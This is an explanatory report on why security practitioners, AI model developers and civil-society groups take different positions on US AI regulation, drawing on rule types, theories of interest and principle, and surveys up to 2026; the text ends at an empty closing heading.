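# Why security practitioners and AI developers differ on AI regulation

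## The groups, the proposed rules and the terms

AI regulation consists of the laws, government orders and official standards that govern how companies build, release and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, much of it has come from the states. According to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. Almost 150 became law. The bills cover subjects from faked election videos to biased hiring software. A smaller set concerns the most capable general-purpose models, which can hold a conversation, write a program and search a large body of code for mistakes.

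Three groups do much of the arguing over that smaller set: security practitioners, companies that train the models, and non-profits that advocate for some public interest. Security practitioners joined the argument because models now find flaws in software and write working attacks on them, so a law about who may use a model also determines who may have the best tools for breaking into computers or protecting them.

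### Who is in each group

A security practitioner protects or tests computer systems for a living. A security chief, usually titled chief information security officer, runs the defences of one organisation, such as a bank or a hospital chain, and answers for its breaches. Vendors sell security products and services to security chiefs. Independent researchers look for flaws in other people's systems, sometimes under a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws to it. Cryptographers design the mathematics that keeps messages and transactions secret, and many work in universities.

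In June 2026 a mixed group of security practitioners petitioned the US government to lift an export order on Fable and Mythos, two models from the developer Anthropic. The trade publication SC Media counted 126 signatures, among them at least 26 current or former security chiefs and 21 chief executives. The signers all opposed the order but disagreed about regulation in general. "Not all of us agree that AI regulation is the right way forward," they wrote in their *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. The profession also has standing lobbies, including the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for better legal treatment of security testing and files comments with governments several times a year. Its advisers come from the bug-bounty firms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti and from larger companies such as Trend Micro, Intel and Microsoft.

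A model developer is a company that trains AI models and releases them or sells access to them. Its control over a model after release depends on whether it publishes the weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers. Customers send requests to those servers, and the company can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model at short notice. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run them, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies. A rule that assumes the developer controls access is therefore an inconvenience for a closed-model company but may be close to a ban for an open-weight one.

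A developer's employees are a separate party from its management, and an engineer may want a rule that the company's lobbyists are trying to defeat. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, is partly based on this distinction. The Legislature's analysis of the bill lists stronger protection for employees who report AI safety violations.

Developers also differ from deployers, the organisations that use someone else's model in their own products or operations. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a single firm can have both roles, since OpenAI trains its GPT models and runs ChatGPT on top of them. Many security chiefs work for deployers, so a rule on deployers becomes their responsibility.

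Civil society organisations are non-profits that argue for a public interest. Digital-rights groups, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, developed through disputes over surveillance, censorship and encryption. Consumer groups, such as Consumer Reports, campaign against unsafe or deceptive products. AI safety groups, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, worry mainly about very large harms, including people losing control of AI systems altogether. Different kinds of groups sometimes work together. In September 2026, Consumer Reports and both safety groups signed a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asking for binding safety standards set by the government rather than by companies.

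The groups overlap. Google was a founding member of the Hacking Policy Council, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, and it also trains some of the world's most capable models. A Google engineer and an adviser at the Center for Democracy & Technology both signed the June letter as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. It makes sense to classify such people by the capacity in which they act. Even then, security bodies and developers agree partly because some companies belong to both groups.

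### One flaw, from discovery to repair

The Heartbleed bug illustrates most of the security terms used in these disputes. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found it in early 2014 in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of the world's websites use to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message and get it back, to confirm that they were still connected. The message included its own length, but OpenSSL didn't check that this length was correct. A stranger could send one byte, claim it was 64,000 bytes, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords or encryption keys.

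The missing check was a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses the flaw, in this case a message with a false length. A proof of concept is a minimal exploit written to show that the flaw is real, usually run against a test machine.

Google reported the Heartbleed flaw privately to OpenSSL's maintainers. Security practitioners call it vulnerability disclosure when the finder reports a flaw to whoever can repair it, usually before telling the public. The maintainers wrote a fix that discards any message shorter than its stated length, and on 7 April 2014 they published the fix and announced the flaw. Every site operator then had to install the update before attackers could work backwards from the fix to the flaw and exploit it. Within days, someone used Heartbleed to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 people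 from Canada's tax agency.

Those 900 people had not written OpenSSL or chosen it. Their loss was an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. The false-length message is also an example of dual use, because an administrator can send it to test her own server and a thief can send it to steal data. Curl and Rozenshtein treat dual use as a central difficulty in regulating AI for security, because a model that finds flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers.

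Flaws in AI models only partly fit the Heartbleed pattern. The most common kind is a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. It can't be traced to a single missing check, and a company that blocks one phrasing may leave others open. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* also describes generative AI as lacking the settled norms for disclosing flaws that cybersecurity has. According to the brief, none of the seven leading developers examined offered comprehensive protection to outside testers, and some companies had suspended the accounts of people who reported problems.

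### Six types of rule

Pre-release approval means that a government must test or license a model before its developer may release it. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a version in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would cover systems whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, and publishing open weights would count as release. As introduced, the bill requires developers to take part in the tests before release but sets no pass mark. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a stricter rule, a full licence, in the MONITOR Act, a December 2026 bill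 under which no advanced model could be released without approval.

An export control is a legal limit on giving a technology to foreigners, and it can apply to foreigners inside the country. The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos, for example, required Anthropic to block foreign nationals wherever they were, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers.

A published safety plan sets out how a developer will manage the dangers of its models. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires one from any company that has trained a model above the same 10^26 threshold and has annual revenue over $500 million. The plan must deal with catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The company, rather than the state, chooses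 the risk thresholds. It must publish them and keep to them, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it does not.

Incident reporting is a duty to tell a regulator or the public about a security or safety failure within a set time. SB 53 also includes this duty. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrower than a security practitioner might expect, since it covers theft of a model's weights only if death or bodily injury results. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will learn of incidents mainly through an anonymised annual summary that starts in 2027.

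Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that one's product or conduct caused. Ordinary law already imposes it, and people have sued AI companies without a special statute, so a new law may only remove a defense. California's AB 316, for example, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. Liability takes effect after the harm, but Curl and Rozenshtein observe that the prospect of paying also changes what companies do beforehand. They weigh this benefit against the burden on victims, who bear the loss first and then have to find a lawyer. For fast harms, such as an attack on a power grid, they think compensation may come too late to matter and prevention seems better. However, prevention requires lawmakers to guess the harm in advance, and they may guess too broadly.

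Legal protection for researchers usually takes the form of a research safe harbour, a promise or law that shields people who test systems in good faith from lawsuits, prosecution or loss of access. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* describes a standard promise written by HackerOne. It binds only companies that adopt it, which agree to authorise responsible testing of their AI systems. Legislation or an official exemption could apply more widely. In the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the council and a group of academics asked the US Copyright Office to exempt good-faith AI research from a ban on getting round digital locks. Without such protection, outside testing depends largely on the developer's consent. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI picks its outside testers through an application process and decides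 which of them to engage.

| Type of rule | Who would have to comply | Whom it is meant to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release approval | Developers of the largest models, including open-weight ones | The public, from a model not yet released |
| Export control | The developer, which must shut out foreign users and staff | The country, from foreign adversaries |
| Published safety plans | Large developers | The public and regulators, who can check conduct against the plan |
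| Incident reporting | Developers in SB 53; deployers under some proposals | Anyone exposed to a repeat of the same failure |
| Liability | Whichever developer or deployer a court holds responsible | People who have suffered harm |
| Legal protection for researchers | Companies and prosecutors, who give up a legal threat | Good-faith testers, and indirectly the users of what they test |

Any of these rules can come with preemption, which is when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Preemption affects how each side values a bill, since a modest federal duty may burden a developer less than the state laws it displaces. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a September 2026 Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, the three leading bills of December 2026 would leave stronger state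 laws in force.

### How much regulation, or which type

The groups may differ over how much regulation they want or over which type. If they differ over the amount, it should be possible to rank the six rules from mildest to strictest and find that each group accepts every rule up to some point and none beyond it. If they differ over the type, their preferences will cross, with one group accepting liability but rejecting licences and another doing the reverse. This test is harder to apply because people can disagree about which rules are stricter. A safe harbour costs a government almost nothing, but a company that relies on the threat of a lawsuit to keep testers away may object to it more than to a reporting duty.

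Surveys are one of five kinds of evidence on the question. They reach people who never write to a government, and they can show how opinion splits within a profession. They are less useful when people are asked only whether AI needs "more regulation", because respondents may have any of the six rules in mind.

Written submissions show what an organisation asked for, sometimes down to the clause. But the agency requesting them picks the topics, and replies tend to come from organisations with policy staff. When a US standards agency sought advice on its duties under a 2023 executive order on AI, the Hacking Policy Council focused on testing and red teaming (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). Its silence on other parts of the order does not necessarily mean it approved of them.

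An organisation that takes a position on a bill commits itself publicly when the outcome matters. These positions are hard to interpret because bills combine several measures. The September draft that Stan described included a duty of care for AI companies, a government power to block unsafe models, and preemption, and a supporter might have wanted only one of the three.

Historical cases, such as US export controls on encryption, show what people did once a rule took effect and whose predictions came true, but the choice of precedent matters a great deal. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that export controls have fared far worse on software and data than on physical goods, so the record on machine parts may be a poor guide to models.

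The June 2026 order is the one recent event, and it shows how people acted at short notice when they stood to lose a working tool. People who signed against it may have objected to export controls, to how the government handled this one, or just to losing the tool.

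## Theories of why a group supports or opposes a rule

A security chief's reason for signing the June 2026 petition affects what she will do about the next rule. Four possible explanations for such positions are who bears the consequences when a system fails, what a profession has learned from its work, how a rule affects a group's revenue and tools, and what the group thinks is right. One person can act on several of these at once, but separating them is useful because each implies that something different would change her mind.

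### Who pays when a system fails

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless, and widespread fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but used the money more effectively, and they suffered much less fraud. Anderson concluded that one should expect problems wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails.

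Ordinary computer owners can have the same weak incentives as the British banks. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that someone might happily spend $100 on software to protect her own computer, but not even $1 to stop attackers using it against Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed that network operators pay the cost of such attacks when they came from their networks. The operators could then press their customers to install protection. Economists and computer scientists built a field around such problems. Anderson recalled in *Security Economics* that they held their first workshop in June 2002 and that their work later began to influence policy.

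This argument was originally about why systems are insecure. It becomes a theory of political positions if we assume that a company supports a rule when the rule saves the company more than it costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reporting duty costs a developer $2 million a year, and that its reports help other organisations prevent $20 million of losses a year. The duty is worth $18 million a year overall, but its value to the developer depends on how much of the $20 million the developer would otherwise have had to pay.

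| Developer's share of the losses | Losses it avoids | Cost of reporting | Net effect | Expected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1m | $2m | $1m worse off | Opposes the duty |
| 10% | $2m | $2m | None | Indifferent |
| 60% | $12m | $2m | $10m better off | Supports the duty |

The break-even share is the cost of complying divided by the losses prevented, or 10% here. A liability law that raised the developer's share of losses from 5% to 60% would turn it from an opponent into a supporter, even if the reporting duty and the company's staff stayed the same. The theory therefore predicts that positions will change when the law changes who pays for losses.

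The example leaves out voluntary reporting and lawsuits. A developer with a 60% share could report voluntarily, so it needs another reason to want a law. It might benefit from its rivals' reports, or worry about looking less safe than companies that don't report. Reports can become evidence in lawsuits. If they helped plaintiffs win an extra $11 million a year, the developer would again be $1 million worse off and would oppose the duty. Keeping reports out of public records, as SB 53 does, reduces that risk.

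At a 5% share, the duty costs the developer $1 million and gives everyone else $19 million. Everyone else often loses the argument anyway, and the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why. If 1.9 million people share the $19 million equally, each gains $10 whether or not they campaign, so hardly anyone will lobby a senator for it. The developer bears the whole $1 million loss, so it is worth hiring someone to prevent it. Small groups with a lot at stake per member therefore organise more easily than large groups with little at stake per member. Olson's argument explains which groups campaign but not what they want.

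Anderson applied the economics of incentives to testers as well. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for evaluating secure products, the government carried out the evaluations it relied on. Under a later scheme, the Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory and can look for one that asks few questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed Common Criteria evaluations and found none satisfactory. That is one expert's experience, but it suggests that a developer could accept testing in general and still fight hard over who hires the tester.

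Nobody has real figures for the table above. A company can estimate the cost of reporting, but the losses prevented depend on attacks that haven't happened. A defender of the theory can reply that it doesn't need exact sums, since we can still check whether a developer's support rises with its share of the losses. This reply is less helpful for people who wouldn't pay in any case, such as an independent researcher who bears almost none of the loss when someone misuses a model but may have firm opinions about incident reporting.

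### What a profession learns from its work

In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expertise and international policy, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argued that officials who don't understand a problem turn to specialists, especially after a crisis. The specialists may then influence what the officials see as their own interests. Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and policy aims.

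Security practitioners as a whole do not fit this definition of an epistemic community. Haas treated economists as a profession because they have similar training but no common political commitments. A school of economists, such as the Keynesians, could be an epistemic community. The nearest equivalent in security may be the researchers who believe that publishing flaws gets them fixed.

A calculation in Anderson's 2001 paper illustrates a causal belief that could unite such a group. It assumes a program with a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one flaw a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find thousands, but will probably still miss the one the attacker found. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will dislike a rule that takes testing time away from defenders but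 not attackers, regardless of how the rule affects their income. If AI models allowed defenders to find nearly every flaw first, they should become less worried about such a rule.

Haas expected the experts in an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about cause and effect, whereas he expected an interest group to carry on. Findings that clearly undermine such beliefs are rare in security, so it may be easier to compare people with similar experience and different employers. If experience determines their views, a security tester at a bank should agree with one at a model developer. Research on epistemic communities offers limited help with this comparison. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) found that the idea had developed little since 1992 and that most studies looked narrowly at groups of scientists.

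Paul Sabatier, another political scientist, wanted to explain policy over longer periods, so in the 1980s he and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the advocacy coalition framework. It sorts everyone trying to influence a policy, including officials and journalists, by what they believe and whom they work with. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) describes three levels of belief. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as the importance of individual freedom. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one field, as in the view that governments should not control access to AI models. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as whether a company should have 15 or 30 days to report an incident.

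According to the framework, people form a coalition when they share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions. They should compromise on details before core beliefs, and their allies and opponents should stay the same for a decade or so. Coalition members also tend to exaggerate how powerful and malicious their opponents are, which gives them another reason to stick together. A coalition should therefore survive a change in who profits from a rule. The evidence is mixed. Weible and Nohrstedt report that some coalition members stayed loyal for years and others defected.

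AI regulation may also be too new for stable coalitions to have formed. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, surveyed organisations in three new areas of Swiss policy: fracking, food waste and antimicrobial resistance. Shared beliefs did not reliably lead organisations to work together. In the fracking dispute, 18 of the 22 organisations favoured restrictions, but only six of these belonged to the group that put ecology first. On antimicrobial resistance, the five organisations that resisted market regulation coordinated more with the larger camp than its members did with one another. The samples are small and all Swiss, but the results fit what political scientists call "coalitions of convenience".

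This can be reconciled with Sabatier's decade-long alliances. Ingold and colleagues note that researchers expect existing coalitions to carry over when an older policy field absorbs a new issue. Cryptographers and digital-rights groups were already allies in the encryption disputes of the 1990s. A dispute over who may use AI to find vulnerabilities could revive that alliance, while a dispute over liability for chatbots might produce only temporary ones.

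### Revenue, rivals and tools

Groups that support a law for different reasons can still get it passed. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 paper by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes such a coalition behind the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists wanted the closures on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted them because they shut down legal competitors. Yandle came to the idea after reviewing proposed regulations for the government. He had expected companies to oppose costly rules but found that some were afraid of losing them.

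Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle advised looking at the details of a rule to see who was behind it. For example, bootleggers would support a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking. His favourite case from the 1970s was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Groups tied to dirty coal in the eastern United States celebrated, as did most environmental groups, but producers of cleaner western coal had no reason to. Yandle treated stricter standards for newcomers and exemptions for existing plants as signs that a commercial interest was behind a rule.

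An AI equivalent would be a licence that covers new models but exempts those already on sale. A safety group might support it to prevent a catastrophe, and an established developer might support it to slow down competitors. A closed-model company could also gain from a licence that burdens open-weight rivals most. SB 53 fits the pattern less well because its revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from publishing a safety plan, including the newcomers that an established developer would most like to burden.

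Security practitioners have commercial interests too. A vendor of monitoring software may sell more if customers have to report incidents, and a bug-bounty firm benefits when the law protects testers. Many others sell nothing that depends on AI rules but want to keep using a model that saves them weeks of work.

This explanation differs from the one about who pays for failures because it also counts the effect on competitors. A company might support a rule that raises its own costs and prevents none of its losses if the rule hurts its rivals more. Its support should then depend on the rule's details. If lawmakers removed the exemption for existing models but kept the safety requirement, the developer should lose interest in the rule, while the safety group should still support it.

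Some evidence suggests that commercial interests influence positions on AI. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, studied responses to public consultations on European AI rules. Every type of organisation supported some regulation, but businesses wanted laxer rules than others did, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. A general business dislike of regulation would not explain the difference between countries. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes research on news coverage of AI events. The research found 27 patterns of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to act in companies' interests. These findings help explain how companies exert influence more than why they want a particular rule.

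The main problem with explaining positions by interests is that one can find an interest behind any position, so the theory can't predict which position a group will take. If a developer supports a licence, one can say it wants to keep out rivals. If it opposes the licence, one can say it wants to save money, and if it says nothing, that it is leaving the lobbying to a trade association. Yandle wrote that bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere", and *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by another economist who had worked in government, calls the phenomenon universal.

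The best way to test whether a developer's interests explain its position is to predict the position before the developer announces it. An analyst can write down what the rule would cost the company and its competitors, and which clause should matter most to the company. If the developer then backs a version that helps its competitors, the analyst was wrong. Tallberg and colleagues similarly set out expectations and tested them on the consultation data. If a company has already taken a position, the analyst can predict how it will respond to an amendment. Prediction works less well for vague interests such as reputation, since almost any position will improve a company's reputation with somebody.

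### Principle

Yandle's Baptists, if sincere, would want the bars closed even if it cost them money. In technology policy, some groups oppose controls on software because they regard publishing code as speech and think people should not need a government's permission to speak. Others defend open research because outsiders need to see the work to check it.

The case for open research overlaps with professional experience because it includes a claim about how mistakes are found. New evidence could help distinguish the two. If a good study found that publishing exploits led to many more attacks and hardly any more repairs, a researcher who favoured publication because it gets flaws fixed should reconsider. A free-speech group would not need to, because it objected to the government's power over publication.

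A group acting on principle should also keep to its position when doing so is against its interests or helps someone it dislikes. Weible and Nohrstedt list a related hypothesis from Sabatier's framework: leaders of groups formed for a cause have less freedom in the positions they express than leaders of groups formed for material gain. A trade association can accept a bad clause in exchange for a good one if its members gain overall. A free-speech group that accepted a licensing law as part of such a trade might lose the supporters who joined because of free speech. This makes principle harder to separate from interest, because the group's income may depend on its consistency.

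Stated principles are weak evidence of why a group supports or opposes a rule, since few organisations will admit to arguing for their own profits. In *Justifying AI Regulation*, Kajava, Gonzalez Torres and colleagues (2025) examined how companies, academics, non-profits and public bodies responded to the EU's AI Act. They found that respondents used similar justifications for different ends, and suggest that they may have shared a tactical sense of which arguments work. The arguments could still be sincere, since two people can both care about safety and disagree about what is safe. But the finding is a reason to give more weight to what a group does when its principle conflicts with its interests.

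### An export ban that unites developers and security teams

A group's opposition to an export ban is by itself weak evidence of its motives, because any of these explanations can lead to opposition. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ban on foreign users costs a developer $40 million a year in profit. A security firm that employs foreigners has to stop using the model and spends an extra $3 million on manual testing. The ban prevents $60 million of losses from foreign attacks, mostly to hospitals, shops and other third parties. The developer would have paid 5% of those losses, or $3 million, and the security firm none.

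The developer is then $37 million worse off and the security firm $3 million worse off, so both oppose the ban, even though it leaves everyone combined $17 million better off. If the ban prevented only $30 million of losses, it would do more harm than good, but it would cost the developer about the same and the security firm exactly the same. A legislator therefore can't judge from their agreement whether the ban is a good idea. Making the developer liable for the losses would not easily divide them. Even if it had to pay 60% of them, the ban would save it $36 million and still leave it $4 million worse off.

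Changes to the ban, or new evidence about it, would reveal more.

| Reason for opposing the ban | What should end the opposition | What should make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | A liability law that makes the developer pay more than two-thirds of the losses | Proof that the ban protects people whose losses the developer doesn't pay |
| Professional experience | Good evidence that the ban hinders attackers more than defenders | An exemption for the practitioner's own employer |
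| Commercial interest and tools | For the security firm, an exemption that restores its access | Proof that the ban prevents attacks on other people |
| Principle | An end to the government's power to decide who may use the model | Exemptions, compensation or new evidence |

An exemption for approved security firms is probably the easiest of these changes for a government to make. It would divide the security practitioners. Those who only wanted their tool back would stop objecting, while those who thought that foreign defenders also needed the model would continue to object. So would the developer, which would still be losing $37 million a year.

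## What surveys of security professionals, AI researchers and the public find

No published poll seems to have asked security practitioners whether they object to export controls on principle or mainly want their tools back. Pollsters have asked security professionals about AI regulation in general, cybersecurity law and how their employers use AI, and have asked AI researchers and the public different questions.

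### Security professionals

ISC2, which certifies security professionals, surveyed 1,123 of them online in November and December 2023, and 82% saw a need for comprehensive and specific regulations on the safe and ethical use of AI (ISC2, 2024). The respondents were all ISC2 members, and the survey was about public language models such as ChatGPT (Crouse, 2024, *ISC2 Research*). The word "use" may also have made some respondents think of rules for deployers rather than for model developers.

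When ISC2 asked who should regulate AI, 63% chose governments working together across borders, 54% chose national governments, and 28% chose self-regulation by the private sector. Only 3% wanted AI to stay unregulated. These figures add up to 148%, so respondents could evidently pick more than one answer. At least 17% must have picked both government options, and some who favoured self-regulation may also have wanted government rules.

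These answers are three years old, and many respondents were not yet using AI tools that a rule could take away. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* describes a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company. The share of IT and security professionals actively using AI in their cybersecurity strategy rose from 50% to 78% in one year. A rule limiting access to models would affect far more of them today than in 2023.

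The most recent survey on regulation is much smaller. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026, so some could have answered before the June export order and others after it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group. It sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed questionnaire. The researchers warn that the sample, 87% of whom had worked for the US government, may contain too many people who already think AI is an important policy issue.

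Forty-two of the 111 answered optional questions on cybersecurity. Asked for the most effective way to regulate AI cyber risks, about 15 chose federal minimum standards combined with rules for each sector, 13 chose sector rules alone, and 11 chose mandatory federal requirements for all sectors. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine these answers to report that 93% favour some regulatory standard. That probably overstates support, because a respondent who disliked all three options could still have picked the one most likely to work. The three-way split is more useful because it shows that even people who accept regulation disagree about its form. It is unclear how many of the 42 were security practitioners. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe them as mostly cybersecurity experts, but only 16% of all participants, or about 18 people, named cybersecurity as a main area of expertise.

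In the same group, 85% favoured oversight before AI systems reach advanced hacking abilities, such as finding vulnerabilities without help. But 92% thought that current systems could already do this, so by their own estimate it is too late for oversight to come first. A smaller majority, 57%, expected AI to favour attackers over defenders in the near future. Anderson's 2001 calculation also supports this belief, which could lead a practitioner to want strict limits on models, or to want defenders to get the best models as soon as possible.

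Surveys about cybersecurity law find support for tougher rules, but this is a different subject from AI regulation. In 2025 the Chartered Institute of Information Security (CIISec), a British professional body, surveyed its members and other people in the field. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CIISec*, 69% thought cybersecurity laws were not strict enough, and 56% wanted senior managers to face sanctions, prosecution or fines after serious incidents. The laws respondents considered most significant for the profession were two EU measures on the security of essential services and financial firms, and a similar British bill. A security chief could want stricter cybersecurity laws for hospitals and still oppose a restriction on the AI model she uses to test a hospital's network.

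The CIISec survey also found that 91% of respondents would hold boards responsible, while 31% would hold security chiefs responsible. This may reflect self-interest, since the respondents work in security and would rather not take the blame, or experience, since boards control the budget. BetaNews' *Boards should bear ultimate responsibility for cybersecurity* also reports that respondents named mandatory, responsible disclosure and more data sharing as steps the profession could take immediately. This is the closest that the results from security professionals come to support for incident reporting, but it concerns security in general and has no percentage attached.

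Security chiefs have reason to care about who is responsible, because some already face personal legal exposure. Oxford Economics surveyed 650 of them in July and August 2025 for Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), and 78% were concerned about their own liability for security incidents. Splunk sells security software, so it benefits when security chiefs are worried. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure which law they would prefer. A worried chief might welcome a clear list of duties, because she could later prove she had met them, but she might also resist a reporting duty for fear of lawsuits.

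In the largest recent poll, the professional association ISACA (2026) surveyed more than 3,400 people in auditing, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. Its published results are mostly about respondents' own organisations and barely cover law. Only 38% said their organisation had a comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. Many deployers might therefore struggle to meet a short reporting deadline, whether or not their staff support one.

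Polls reported since the June order have not filled the gap. SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches* (2026) covers a July report by Bitdefender, another security vendor, which surveyed over 1,200 professionals in six countries. The reported findings are about threats, such as malware that rewrites itself, and obstacles to reducing them.

### AI researchers

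Surveys of AI researchers are an imperfect guide to what model developers think, since most respondents work at universities. Employees' open letters reflect the views of people who work more closely with the models, but only those who agree with a letter sign it.

The largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026 but uses answers from June and July 2024. The survey team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv and offered no payment. About 7.6% started the questionnaire, and the final analysis used 4,260 responses, roughly 4% of those invited. The respondents worked in 92 countries, and 77% were at universities or research organisations.

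Two-thirds agreed that "the people who create AI systems should be held responsible" for the systems' real-world effects. Researchers who agreed may have had public criticism or dismissal in mind rather than lawsuits, so the result doesn't necessarily show support for legal liability. University researchers may also have been thinking of companies rather than themselves.

Comparing AI researchers in industry and academia helps to test whether employers shape people's views. Employers seem to have little effect on views about training data. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers thought AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before using their work. The difference was not statistically significant, even though such a rule would be expensive for many AI companies. Industry researchers were, however, more likely to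 think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. "Industry" here includes any company that employs an AI researcher, so these results may not apply to the few companies that train the most capable models.

Most of the researchers also wanted advanced models to be open source. The survey did not define "open source", but many of the researchers would presumably dislike a licensing rule that made it harder to publish weights. On this question, AI researchers may be closer to security practitioners who want to inspect the models they use than to closed-model developers.

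An older survey asked about something closer to pre-release approval. In September and October 2019, researchers contacted 3,030 people with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the survey (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Of these, 68% wanted AI safety to have higher priority, and 59% supported prepublication review of work that might have harmful effects. They had in mind review by research institutions, not a government agency. The distinction matters because respondents had little trust in the US government or military to shape AI in the public interest. On a trust scale from 0 to 3, those doing research in the United States gave the military an average of 0.73, whereas the American public had given it 1.56.

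### The public

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,330 adult US citizens, conducted mostly online between 17 February and 20 March 2026. In the survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said "too little". Even among the small group who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43% said this.

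*What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, asked 1,690 adults about particular rules. The survey ran from 18 to 29 June 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the government. Of those surveyed, 89% would require companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share would require independent review. 81% thought the government should be able to block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". This wording may inflate support because it assumes that the risk has already been established, whereas in the hard cases the developer and the government disagree about whether there is one.

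Respondents did not have much faith in either side of the dispute. When Verasight asked whom they trusted more to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and more than half chose neither. Asked why AI companies propose regulations, 43% said it was mainly to benefit themselves, while 9% saw a genuine attempt to protect the public.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found similar support in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation.

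Pollsters have rarely asked about export controls. In a 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans reported by TIME, 63% supported making it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. This is not good evidence of public support for the June 2026 order, which was not limited to adversaries.

### Whether the groups disagree

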